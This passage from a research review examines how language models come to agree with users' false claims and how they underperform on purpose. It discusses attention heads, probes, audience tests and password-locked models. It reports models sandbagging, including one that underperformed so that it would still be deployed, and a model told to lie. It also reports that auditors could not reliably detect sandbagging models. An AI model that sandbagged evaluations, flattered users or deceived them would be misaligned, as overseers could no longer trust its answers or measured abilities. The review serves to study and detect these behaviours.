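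Seven of the ten heads were already among the strongest in the version of Llama without instruction training. But the average effect of the ten strongest heads in the trained version rose from 0.051 before that training to 0.116 after it, measured on the recovery scale. The heads that fetch answers hardly changed. This fits the finding by Waldis and colleagues that instruction training mostly affects how a model uses information when it produces an answer. Here, the training seems to have given the user's view more weight.

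In speech production terms, the user's claim changes the message, because it influences which content the model selects. The late heads then do the same job as in an honest answer. This meets one condition for a late-layer expression stage, which is that it should put true and false answers into words in the same way. But such a stage should also start from a settled answer, and here the late layers start without one and choose the content as well as preparing it for output.

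Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, independently found a similar mechanism for persuasive text. They placed a short passage arguing for a wrong option before the answer choices and looked for heads whose ordinary output would restore the right answer. In Llama-3 the most important head was in layer 17, where Chen and colleagues saw retrieval begin in the later Llama-3.1. This head copies whichever option it attends to rather than weighing evidence. Changing only where it attended raised the probability of the right option by 42 points on average, compared with 47 points for replacing its whole output.

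Sun and colleagues traced the redirection to earlier heads that pick up key words in the passage, such as the name "Nigeria", and mark the corresponding option. The late head then attends to the marked option. Before this head acts, the vector at the last position shows little sign of any particular option. Afterwards, it falls into one of four clear clusters, one for each answer letter. When persuasion succeeds, the vector lands in the wrong cluster without a gradual loss of confidence in the right answer. The pattern held in four model families.

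They also fitted a small correction to where these heads attend. It raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 points, depending on the model, and kept about 95 per cent of the answers the models gave without persuasion. So the options still differed in ways that could have led the heads to the right one. But the researchers had to train the correction on questions with known answers, and it may partly have learned to avoid whichever option the passage promotes.

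Neither study shows why the user's claim has so much influence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) points out that research on these mechanisms has generally not examined what the components do apart from sycophancy, and that the heads that pass on a user's mistake may also let a model accept a correction.

### When the user only asks "Are you sure?"

Sharma and colleagues report a conversation about rice producers in which the user objects without naming another country, so there would be no preferred answer for an opinion head to use.

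Chen and colleagues tested this kind of pushback by copying each head's output from the first round, just before the model gave its correct answer, into the second round. Only four of the ten most important heads were the same as when the user proposed an answer, and the correlation across all the early heads fell to 0.27. Some heads worked against sycophancy when the user named an alternative but contributed to it under bare pushback. Probes on several of these heads could read the original, correct answer after the user had objected.

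The researchers conclude that these heads suppress the original answer, which lets another take its place. This would be a suppressed message, like a frank remark that a speaker has ready but holds back. It is the closest thing to overruling in their data. Each account may therefore be right about some conversations, depending on whether the user supplies a replacement answer.

The evidence for suppression is weaker than the evidence for opinion heads. The correct answer is already in the transcript by the second round, so a probe may be detecting a letter that the head has just picked up from there. The two prompts also differ by a whole exchange, not only by the objection. Measuring whether these heads directly lower the logit of the correct letter would be a better test. The effect is also uncommon in two of the three models. Pushback changed 38.6 per cent of known answers in Llama but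 10.7 per cent in Mistral and 0.8 per cent in Gemma, where the 12 usable examples were too few to analyse.

Earlier work on pushback found where in a model sycophancy can be detected, but not what the information there does. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), a probe on the residual stream of a Gemma-3 model detected sycophancy with 99.6 per cent accuracy at layer 15. Probes on individual attention heads were accurate for only a small number of heads, in the middle layers. Adjusting such heads can reduce sycophancy. But a head whose activity predicts that the model will give in might carry the user's objection, suppress the old answer or retrieve the new one, and these belong to different steps.

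### Reasons for agreeing, at different depths

People may agree with a false claim out of warmth, ambition or fear of an argument. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) asked whether a model represents similar differences. They ran Gemma-2-9B on 948 situations involving social pressure, each under four system prompts. One prompt was neutral, and the other three described an assistant that agrees out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. The researchers then subtracted the neutral run's vectors from those of the other three to isolate what was specific to each kind of agreement.

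The three kinds were hard to tell apart in the replies. A classifier that saw only the text was right 57.8 per cent of the time, while probes separated them perfectly from layer 14 on. Separation was clearest at layer 18, but removing the relevant directions there had almost no effect on the output. The same intervention had up to 80 times as much effect at layer 22 for warmth and at layer 26 for conflict avoidance. The logit lens showed nearly the same likely tokens for all three kinds until about layer 23, and the output settled around layers 32 and 33 of the model's 42.

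At first glance, the model represents a manner of agreeing first, uses it several layers later, and selects words later still. Chen and colleagues' results for the same model fit this order, since answer retrieval began at layer 28. This order would also be natural for a speaker, who decides what attitude to take before choosing words.

The causal evidence is weak, however. Removing the directions changed the model's output less than 7 per cent as much as disabling the whole layer did, even at the depth where removing them mattered most. "80 times as much" is a multiple of a very small number. Adding the directions to a neutral run had a much larger effect, reproducing 98 per cent of the shift for approval-seeking and 86 per cent for warmth, though only 40 per cent for conflict avoidance. So the directions can produce a style of agreement, but the model doesn't depend on them.

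The perfect separation may also be due in large part to the system prompts, which differ in wording and so leave different traces in the vectors whatever the model goes on to do. A probe trained on cases without these prompts, where only the situations differed, still separated the three kinds with 96.7 per cent accuracy at layer 18, but situations written to evoke warmth or conflict differ in wording too. Because the experiment compares styles of agreeing, it provides little evidence about whether the model had a right answer that it gave up. At most, it suggests that part of the message forms before the words do.

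### What the disagreement turns on

Much of the disagreement is about which information the model has. Pandey looks for a sign that the user's claim is false, while Chen and colleagues look for the right answer at the point where the model is about to give one. A network could have the first without the second. For example, some heads might mark Sydney as wrong while others steer the model toward it, without Canberra ever becoming a candidate. The model would then agree with the user despite registering the error, as Pandey maintains, and would never have chosen the right answer, as Chen and colleagues' results suggest.

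The prompts encourage this difference. "Am I correct?" needs only a verdict, so a model can reject Sydney without retrieving any other city. Chen and colleagues have the model complete a sentence that begins "I believe the answer is", which requires an answer. If the same model registers errors in one format and follows the user in the other, the two results don't conflict, because they are about different messages.

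For questions that do require an answer, the studies agree more on what they observed than on how they describe it. In Llama-3.1-8B, both Wang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues saw the right and wrong answers diverge just past the middle of the network, and the right answer had no lead before that point. The patching results favour early bias, since the opinion has an effect several layers earlier. But Joswin and colleagues, working partly with the same model, found that a late layer erases the right answer, which must therefore have been present before that layer. Their probes may have picked up an answer that wasn't output-ready, which the logit lens would miss.

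One could test this by training a probe to identify the right answer in plain runs, then applying it at each layer to opinion runs that end in agreement. If the probe detected the right answer just before retrieval but not afterwards, the model would have had a frank draft of some kind. If the probe never detected it at the last position, early bias would be the better description. Information about all the options passes through these layers in any case, so patching would then be needed to test whether the model could use what the probe had detected.

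None of the results with user opinions looks like failed wording, in which the model would select helium but produce the letter for hydrogen. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the late heads carried the user's answer itself. But nearly all the evidence comes from single letters, single words or the first token of an answer. Nobody in these studies let the model continue and checked whether the rest of the reply fitted the wrong answer. If it did, that would be the clearest sign of a changed message.

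Fixing the start of the reply also removes the opening "You're right", which may commit a chatbot to the wrong city many tokens before it names Canberra or Sydney. Researchers could patch the model at the first word of a free reply, then let it write the rest, to test whether that single early change affects which city it names. They would also need to test larger models, because Chen and colleagues' three models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the one sign of late overruling that Pandey followed from small models to a large one had vanished at 70 billion.

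## Sycophancy in behaviour: a changed mind or only a changed answer

Anna and Ben might both change their answer from Canberra to Sydney when a friend insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Anna still believes it is Canberra but wants to avoid an argument, while Ben decides that the friend probably knows better. Social psychologists would say that Anna yields to normative influence, the wish for acceptance, and Ben to informational influence, the wish to be right. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, explain that normative influence is more likely to show when others are watching, whereas informational influence can change what a person privately believes.

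If someone asks them again in private, Anna should go back to saying Canberra while Ben should still say Sydney, because only Anna was withholding an answer. Researchers can run a similar test on a model by changing who will see its reply.

### When the claim comes from someone else

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Itai Shapira, Myra Cheng and Hadas Orgad tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna. They used multiple-choice exam questions that the models answered correctly on their own. They added to each question a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model found most plausible, and measured how often the models switched to it.

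The models also changed their answers in response to other sources, and they did so far more often after a claim from an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool than after a user's stated belief. The user did have more influence than an unnamed friend whom the user quoted, so being the user had some effect. When the prompt contained one wrong answer from a professor and another from the user, models that changed their answer more often adopted the professor's. If they were mainly deferring to the user, they should have adopted the user's answer more often.

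Models also followed a source more often when the researchers described it as right 90 per cent of the time rather than 50 or 20. A careful person would do the same. Suppose, for illustration, that a question has ten options, and a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.8 and the suggested one 0.05. The odds in favour of the suggestion are then 1 to 16. If the source is right with probability p and its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong options, Bayes' rule gives

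odds after = odds before × p ÷ ((1 − p) ÷ 9)

For a source that is right 90 per cent of the time, the odds become about 5 to 1 in favour of the suggestion, so the model should switch. At 50 per cent, the odds are 9 to 16, so it should keep its answer.

Shapira and colleagues use Bayes' rule as a standard for judging such changes, without assuming that models follow it. By this standard, a user's bare opinion deserves a little weight, and sycophancy means giving it too much. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) applied the same standard to models in *BASIL*. They found that sycophancy increased the error when a model already updated too much in response to evidence, and usually reduced it when the model updated too little, though only by accident.

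### When the user can't see the answer

To test whether having the user as an audience mattered, Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer and could reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. In both versions, they said the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false claim led to about as many wrong answers when the models were told only the grader would see them as when they were told the user would.

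The result would mean little if the models had ignored the instruction, so Shapira and colleagues asked them who would receive the output. They also added a side task with two choices. RELAY earned points only if the user received the reply, and SAFE earned a fixed number regardless. With 0.8 points for RELAY and 0.4 for SAFE, the better choice depended on whether the user would receive the reply. With 0.3 for RELAY and 0.5 for SAFE, SAFE was always better, so the researchers could detect a model that picked RELAY whenever the user would receive the reply. They report that the models understood the instruction and used it when it affected which choice was better.

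If this is right, "knows but does not say" poorly describes much factual sycophancy. The model answers Canberra to a neutral question, but its best estimate may change to Sydney once the user's claim is in the conversation. In that case, the model is like the man who calls a goat a sheep because he thinks it is one, and it has no more accurate answer to withhold. This also fits Chen and colleagues' finding that a user's opinion affects the network before it has retrieved an answer.

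A truth signal, such as the response to false claims that Pandey found in some attention heads, could persist even in a model that has changed its mind. The signal may have been one consideration among several, just as a juror persuaded by a witness still remembers the evidence on the other side. To show that the model is withholding the truth, researchers would need to find that it had settled on Canberra as its answer in the same run in which it wrote Sydney.

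The other objection is that an instruction about the audience may not switch off a trained habit. If training rewarded agreement whenever a user stated a view, the words "I believe the answer is B" could trigger agreement no matter who will read the reply, just as people smile while talking on the phone. The side task doesn't rule this out, because the model has to use the instruction to choose between payoffs, while a habit would operate without it. Neither version rewarded the model for pleasing the user, so the test varied whether the user was present but not whether the user's approval affected the payoff.

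Results from two small open models in the same study help distinguish giving in out of habit from being persuaded. The table shows how often the models gave in to the user, with and without a system prompt against sycophancy.

| What the user does | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama with the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a particular answer | 57.7% | 4.3% | 73.6% | 41.8% |
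| States a belief or a doubt | 57.4% | 21.8% | 51.3% | 48.3% |
| Argues for an answer | 89.7% | 79.2% | 72.1% | 70.1% |

In the top row, the user says things like "I'd be pleased if you said B", which is no evidence that B is correct. Both models often gave in anyway, and updating on evidence can't explain that. They may have been trying to please the user, or they may tend to choose any option the prompt singles out.

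The system prompt had the largest effect when the user expressed only a wish and the smallest when the user gave an argument. So an instruction can suppress some agreement, and the agreement that remains looks more like persuasion. The comparison is rough because the arguments came in a follow-up message, while the wishes came with the question. The prompt also lowered Llama's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 57.0 to 35.9 per cent, so it did more than remove sycophancy.

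### Removing the weights that support sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues also asked whether giving in to users and learning from good sources depend on the same parts of a network. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they estimated what would happen to a sycophantic reply if they set a single weight w to zero:

change in loss ≈ −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

Here ℓ is the loss, which rises as the reply becomes less probable. A positive result means removing the weight should make the reply less likely. The researchers averaged the result over 512 sycophantic replies and excluded weights that mattered most for neutral questions and ordinary instructions. They then set the 1,000 highest-ranking weights, about one in ten million, to zero.

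Llama now gave in to the user 37.5 per cent of the time, down from 57.4, and Qwen 29.4 per cent, down from 51.3. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same parts of the network made almost no difference. Scores on most general tests stayed close to the original.

The pruned models also learned less from reliable sources, even though the examples used to choose which weights to prune included no such sources. The next table shows how far a claim moved the log-odds of the answer it supported.

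| Claim | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user's wrong answer, when the model was right | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| A reliable source's right answer, when the model was wrong | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In Llama, pruning weakened useful correction proportionally more than it weakened sycophancy, while the reverse was true in Qwen. The pruned models could still learn the meaning of arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt, so they hadn't stopped using context altogether.

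When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights matched those selected for sycophancy. By comparison, repeating the sycophancy selection with different examples reproduced 70 to 85 per cent of them. The two behaviours therefore share some weights, but many of the others may be specific to users. Pruning had no consistent effect on excessive praise for a user's work or on validation of a user's conduct, which suggests these depend on something else.

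The commercial models show a similar trade-off. In this comparison, the model had first got half of the questions wrong, and on those the user or source suggested the right answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time and a credible source's 27 per cent. Sonnet 5 did so 78 and 98 per cent of the time. Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic, but it also ignored most of the correct suggestions.

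Opus 5 may simply be less likely to change its answers. To control for this, Shapira and colleagues compared each model with itself under prompts that warned against deferring to the user. Deference to the user and deference to credible sources fell together, and the two drops had a correlation of 0.87. A low sycophancy score can therefore reflect a general resistance to changing answers, so evaluators need to check whether the model still accepts corrections.

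### Where the listener does matter

Models do adjust to an audience when a question has no correct answer. Bito and colleagues had six models vote on whether a group should display an apple or a banana. They assigned each model a private preference and told it that other members wanted the other fruit. Four of the six followed the group more often when the ballot was public than when it was secret. GPT-5.1 did so only when the researchers added that the vote would affect its performance review or that it would keep working with the same people.

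One sentence about the audience can therefore change a model's answer. That makes the small effect of such a sentence on factual questions more informative, though the two studies tested different models.

Models seem to hold back judgements on personal matters. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 200 Reddit posts about conflicts between people. Each model first judged each post as if a stranger had written it, then replied as if the user had. In one post, a juror had hidden a grudge against the defendant and pushed for a conviction. One model called this highly unethical when the juror was a stranger, but was much gentler when the juror was the user.

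Between 27.7 per cent (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3 per cent (Llama-3.3-70B) of critical judgements disappeared when the model addressed the user. Changes in the other direction were rare. This looks like Anna's tact, since the model can state the criticism but leaves it out when addressing the person it concerns. However, the researchers asked for an evaluation only in the stranger's version, so some replies may lack a judgement because nobody requested one. Another of their comparisons avoids this problem by keeping the request the same. In that comparison, adding information about the user's emotional state raised the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Flash's critical judgements disappeared by 17 to 25 percentage points.

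A model may also defer on matters of fact when the user gives it a task. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measured how far a model's expressed confidence in a claim moves with the user's, using prompts screened for new evidence. A score of 0 means it doesn't move, and 20 means it moves about a fifth as far as the user's. In conversation, the leading models ranged from about 0 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2.

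All 18 models scored higher when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, even though the researchers kept only tasks where the truth clearly mattered. Claude Fable 5's score rose to 19. If a model disputes a claim in conversation but writes as if it were true for a task, it probably hasn't been persuaded. The task seems to have changed what the model chose to convey.

### The sentence where the reasoning turns

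Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so researchers can look for where the reasoning turns towards the user's view. Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, did this with four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used science questions that a model answered correctly in more than half of ten neutral attempts. In the test conversations, the user first talked about personal worries or experiences and then suggested a wrong answer.

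The researchers cut the reasoning off before and after each sentence and let the model finish it 20 times from each point:

importance = share correct without the sentence − share correct with it

They call a sentence a sycophantic anchor if its importance is at least 0.5. In one conversation, the user said that a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village, and suggested tidal waves as the answer to a question about plate boundaries. The model at first favoured the right answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. It then wrote that, given what had happened to the village, it was leaning towards tidal waves. The log of the ratio of the right answer's probability to that of tidal waves fell from +5.4 to −2.4.

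In the Llama-based model, 87 per cent of the sycophantic chains contained an anchor, compared with 13 per cent of the correct ones. Anchors were most common 5 to 15 per cent of the way through a chain. Duszenko (2026) sorted the anchors by content in an earlier version of the paper. The largest group, 41 per cent, gave plausible but false reasons about the subject. Another 22 per cent treated the user's suggestion as something the answer had to satisfy, and only 6 per cent openly put supporting the user first. Most anchors therefore read like a change of mind, though the reasons a model writes down may not be what changed its answer.

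An anchor is probably not a single moment of decision. The researchers counted 1,462 sycophantic anchors in this model, or roughly ten for each chain that had any. Accuracy can't fall by 50 percentage points more than twice unless it recovers in between, so either the model swung back and forth many times, or the estimates were noisy because they used only 20 attempts per sentence.

Probes at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, distinguished sycophantic cases from others with 55 to 68 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. At the anchor, accuracy was 73 to 78 per cent. Duszenko and colleagues conclude that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning. They also suggest that the model has to suppress its knowledge of the right answer, which would leave a trace in the activations. If the model does suppress that knowledge, the right answer would be a withheld message.

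However, the fact that a probe can recognise these sentences doesn't show that the right answer is still active. The word "user" is ten times as common in sycophantic anchors as in sentences that commit the model to the right answer, so the probe may partly detect that the model is writing about the user. The probe did better than a classifier given only the text in the Llama-based model, but worse than one in Falcon-H1R-7B.

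Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, used the tuned lens, the corrected form of the logit lens, to follow three other models at ten points in their reasoning. The models often leaned towards the suggested answer before they began reasoning, and the lean then grew, shrank or reversed. Because the researchers grouped the reasoning chains by final answer, some movement towards those answers was inevitable.

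Reasoning usually reduced sycophancy. On questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly without a hint, its agreement with the user's wrong answer fell from 38.3 to 8.2 per cent. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, agreement rose from 8.1 to 17.2 per cent. When a chain of reasoning on a factual question ended in agreement, the most common flaw was an abrupt switch, in which the text supported another answer, or none, and then concluded with the suggested one. In these cases the written reasoning doesn't explain the answer.

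### Is written reasoning planning or speech?

The abrupt switches suggest that reasoning can be separate from the decision, but *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026), which tested five newer models on questions about images, found that the two usually agree. When the user's claim came with the question, the models' rates of sycophancy in the reasoning and in the answer differed by only 1.39 percentage points on average. The same judges labelled both, so one label could have influenced the other.

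To test whether a model's reasoning determined its answer, the researchers replaced the reasoning in cases where the model had given in to every kind of pressure. They inserted the correct reasoning the model had written without pressure and left the user's claim in place. On mathematical problems, 79.2 per cent of the sycophantic answers became correct. On yes-or-no questions about pathology images, only 31.4 per cent did, and the model usually still sided with the user despite its own correct reasoning.

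Written reasoning is already speech in one sense, because the model has put it into words. It can also be part of planning, because later tokens depend on it. The closest human equivalent is talking a problem through silently before replying. In Levelt's theory, such inner speech has also passed through formulation, and the speaker can inspect it and change what they were going to say. The tsunami sentence refers to "the user" in the third person, as someone would when thinking about a listener rather than addressing one.

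The text's role in planning the answer varies with the task. It largely determined the answer in the mathematical problems, but the decision in the pathology questions depended mostly on something else. Even where the text determines the answer, it isn't a message in Levelt's sense, because a message exists before any words. By the time a model writes that it is leaning towards tidal waves, it has already chosen that content, and we have to look for the reason in the activations that produced the sentence.

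## Deliberate underperformance: does the model find the right answer before giving a wrong one?

A student who wants to fail a geography exam could work out that the capital of Australia is Canberra and then choose "Sydney", or she could tick the third box every time without reading the questions. Both methods produce a low score, but only the first involves knowing the answer and withholding it. A language model that underperforms on purpose might use either method, so researchers have to examine its mistakes as well as its score.

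### Told to fail, trained to fail and failing for a goal

In most experiments on sandbagging, researchers tell the model to do badly. This lets them study how a model carries out a decision to answer wrongly, but not whether it would make that decision on its own.

In other experiments, researchers train a model to answer wrongly unless the prompt contains a cue, such as a password. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) uses these password-locked models as stand-ins for future models that might hide what they can do. Supplying the password restores the model's performance, which proves that it hasn't lost the ability. But what researchers find inside such a model may depend on how they trained it. In the paper's auditing exercise, a team of investigators could not reliably tell underperforming models from harmless ones.

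A model may also do badly to achieve a goal, without any instruction to fail. *Lessons from a Chimp* describes an experiment in which a model was given the goal of advancing mathematical research and told that it would not be deployed if more than half of its answers were correct. The model got fewer answers right than it did without this warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. This is the closest parallel to a person planning a lie, because the model had to work out that wrong answers would help. However, research on activations has mostly used models that researchers told or trained to fail.

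In the same paper, published in July 2025, Christopher Summerfield and eleven co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute criticise this field, comparing it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language, in which enthusiastic researchers relied on anecdotes and read too much into ambiguous signs. They argue that if a model gives wrong answers after researchers instruct or train it to, the result may show only that models tend to follow instructions. They add that deceiving someone requires keeping an accurate picture of the facts while conveying a false one, and they advise caution with words like "deceive" when an experiment can't establish both.

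Summerfield and his co-authors answer several objections they expect. One is that a model can scheme and follow instructions at the same time. They reply that scheming on instruction is much less worrying than forming harmful goals unprompted, and that "scheming" is the wrong word for it. Another is that models state their intentions in their written reasoning. They agree that this is suggestive, but the reasoning may only partly reflect how a model reaches its answer. Taylor and colleagues, some of whom work at the same institute, give a practical reason for training models to underperform. Future models may not need to write out any reasoning to decide when to underperform.

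The criticism applies more to claims about a model's motives than to claims about its knowledge. An actor who gives a wrong answer because the script requires it still knows the right one. But researchers have to show that the model was using the right answer when it gave the wrong one.

### Scoring worse than a guesser

*Below-Chance Blindness* describes a test that clinical psychologists use on people who may be faking a memory problem. They ask questions with a fixed set of options, usually two. With two options, a person who remembers nothing will get about half the answers right by guessing. A person who scores far lower must be using some knowledge of the right answers to avoid them.

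Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions with four options each. Guessing gives 25 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much scores vary by luck) of

√(100 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 4.3

A score of 20 could easily be bad luck. A score of 5 is more than four and a half standard deviations below the average for guessing, and someone guessing would do that badly only about once in 8.5 million tests. A score near 25 doesn't rule out faking, because even people who fake rarely score below chance.

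A model might also choose letters without regard to the questions. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, calculate what such a model can expect:

expected score = p_A q_A + p_B q_B + p_C q_C + p_D q_D

Here p_A is the share of questions whose right answer is A, q_A is how often the model chooses A, and likewise for B, C and D. The result can't be lower than the smallest of the four shares. If A is right for only 15 questions in 100, a model that always chooses A gets 15 right without knowing any of the answers.

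Sincere mistakes can also produce a score below chance. Someone who believes that every country's capital is its largest city would get every question wrong on a quiz about the capitals of Australia, Canada, Brazil and Turkey. Researchers can rule out this explanation by checking that the model does well under normal instructions.

Avoiding the right answer takes less knowledge than finding it. Someone who can't decide whether Australia's capital is Canberra or Sydney can avoid both by choosing Lisbon. A score far below chance therefore shows that a model used information about the right answer, but not that it found the answer first.

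### Falling back on a favourite letter

*Below-Chance Blindness*, from April 2026, applied the test to three small models: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. The prompt told them to deliberately perform like a much weaker model. The models answered 500 questions in each of four subjects, with ten options per question, so guessing would score about 10 per cent. None scored below that in any subject, and the lowest score was 15.6 per cent, by Llama in law.

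When instructed to fail, Qwen and Phi kept 61 to 89 per cent of their original answers, depending on the subject. Llama changed far more of its answers, but mostly to E or F, which together made up 58 per cent of its responses. Its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points on physics questions whose right answer was E.

Telling the models to choose the option least likely to be correct worked better. Qwen's accuracy fell to 3.0 per cent in physics and 2.4 per cent in economics, and Phi's scores were similarly low. Both models could avoid right answers, but they didn't do so when they were only told to underperform.

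Even then, the models probably hadn't found all the answers they avoided. Under normal instructions, Qwen had got 33.8 per cent of the physics questions right, as expected if it knew about 26 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest. If it had then avoided the answers it knew and guessed the others, it would have scored about 7 per cent, more than twice what it actually scored when underperforming. It seems to have avoided many right answers by picking implausible options.

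*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026), a follow-up published that month, tested whether Llama was choosing the letter E or the answers that happened to be listed under it. Cacioli rotated the ten options so that each got a new letter. Llama chose E for 51.2 per cent of 2,000 questions in the original order and for 49.9 per cent after the rotation. After the rotation, it got 72.1 per cent of questions right when the right answer was E and 4.3 per cent when the right answer was A.

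These figures suggest that the model was still more likely to choose an answer when it was right. Llama chose E about half the time overall but 72.1 per cent of the time when E was right, whereas a model avoiding the right answer would have chosen E less often when it was right. This resembles Villuri and colleagues' finding that a strong preference for answering YES hid an ordering that still favoured the truth.

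Llama did not always choose E, however. Only 37.3 per cent of its individual answers kept the same letter after the rotation, and Cacioli had decided in advance to conclude that the model followed position only if more than 50 per cent did. The result also comes from one model, because Qwen and Phi again mostly did not follow the instruction.

Training can produce the same shortcut. Gan and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to imitate a weaker model's answers, then varied the strength of this training to reach particular scores. As the score fell, a larger share of the new errors were answer D, up to 97 per cent. In two Llama models, the errors concentrated on A instead.

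At one setting, the Qwen model got 52.6 per cent of the questions right. The researchers measured the average change in each letter's logit on half of the questions and subtracted it from that letter's logit on the other half. Accuracy rose to 73.2 per cent, recovering about half of the accuracy the model had lost. Much of this failure therefore came from a miscalibrated output step.

### Larger models avoid the right answer

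Gan and colleagues also asked two much stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer four-option questions at a given fraction of their normal ability.

| Requested share of normal score | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% |
| 20% (30% for Gemini) | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Neither model could reach an intermediate score, but at the lowest levels both gave wrong answers almost every time. A preference for particular letters could not bring the score down to 1.2 per cent on these questions, so the models must have used information about the right answers.

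*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. Their figures imply that it got about 6.5 per cent of school science questions right when the prompt encouraged it to fail, compared with about 25 per cent expected from guessing.

A small model can also fall below chance if the instruction is simple enough. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, had Llama-3.1-8B label simple statements as true or false. Its accuracy was 97 per cent normally and 10 per cent when the prompt told it to be deceptive and judge the statements incorrectly. With two options, the model only has to reverse its verdict. An instruction to perform badly doesn't specify how, and choosing E is one way to follow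 it.

### Where the intention to fail takes effect

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) studied a version of the Canberra case in which they told Llama-3.1-8B to lie about the capital of Australia. They applied the logit lens at the formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply. In the middle and late layers at these positions, the lens showed wrong cities such as Sydney and Melbourne before the model had written anything.

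Disabling parts of the network showed that these positions helped produce the lie. They picked up information about the question's subject at around layer 10 of 32 and about the instruction to lie at around layers 11 and 12. The result passed to the last position at around layer 13. When Huan and colleagues silenced 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, it lied no more often than it normally made mistakes.

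Told to give an untrue account of Jeff Bezos in a longer reply, the model described him as a line cook from New Orleans known for his jambalaya. The details all fit one false story, as one would expect if the message itself were false. With 20 heads silenced, the model described him as the founder of Amazon. But silencing them may only have kept the instruction to lie from affecting the reply, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model retrieved the truth before lying.

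Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, tested at which layers the intention to fail has its effect. They made three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters underperform in different ways. They told some to answer wrongly, trained others to do so unless a password was present, and rewarded others for wrong answers whenever the prompt mentioned an evaluation. They then averaged the vectors from honest runs and from failing runs, and took the difference as a direction. Their edit changed a failing run only along that direction:

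new vector = old vector + (honest value − current value) × direction

The rest of the vector, including anything the model had computed about the question, stayed the same. Editing a single layer restored at least 70 per cent of the lost accuracy in 28 of 33 models, and the median recovery was 96 per cent.

The edit worked only in certain layers. In one password-trained Llama-3 model, the signal to fail grew most at layer 15 of 32, and the answer settled at around layer 22. Editing any one layer from 11 to 19 largely restored the right answers, but editing later layers did not. Tan and colleagues compare the signal to a sticky note in the margin of an exam paper, which the student reads before writing an answer, so erasing it afterwards has no effect.

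This is evidence against late suppression. If the last layers held back a right answer that was ready, removing the signal just before those layers should still restore that answer. In this model, the wrong answer is in place about ten layers before the end, so the intention to fail seems to influence which answer the model chooses, which makes it part of message planning. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) found that a similar edit recovers hidden answers in password-trained models from several families, with up to 32 billion parameters.

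It is less clear whether the model finds the right answer before choosing a wrong one. People are slower when they lie, which suggests that they often have to hold back the truth, but a model runs the same layers whatever it answers, so timing can't provide the same evidence. Tan and colleagues estimate when an answer settles by finding the layer where questions that get the same final letter start to have similar vectors. Because this measure groups questions by the letter the model outputs, it could miss a right answer that appeared in an earlier layer and was then replaced. Grouping the vectors by the right letter would be a simple way to look for one. Some of the failing models gave the same letter for every question, so they may have answered without ever working out the right answer.

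The way researchers install the behaviour also affects where the answer is lost. In another 15 models, a second round of training had caused the whole vector to change across many layers when the password was missing, and no single-layer edit recovered the answers.

Long and colleagues infer that the model keeps the fact and that later layers switch the word. Their probes could predict whether the model would answer "True" or "False", with or without an instruction to deceive, and were most accurate at around layer 14 in Llama. But when the model follows the instruction to deceive, its planned answer is always the opposite of the fact, so a probe trained on such runs could be detecting either one. If it was detecting the planned answer, the switch had already happened by the middle of the network. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their probes can't establish the cause.

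### How attention heads work together

Niyigaba and colleagues borrowed a method from brain-network research, some of which has found that connections between brain regions shift when people lie. They gave four models, with 20 to 70 billion parameters, the same 400 questions with instructions to answer honestly and with instructions to fail. They measured how closely the outputs of each pair of attention heads varied together across questions, and treated the top quarter of pairs as connected. They also grouped heads that tended to vary together in the honest runs.

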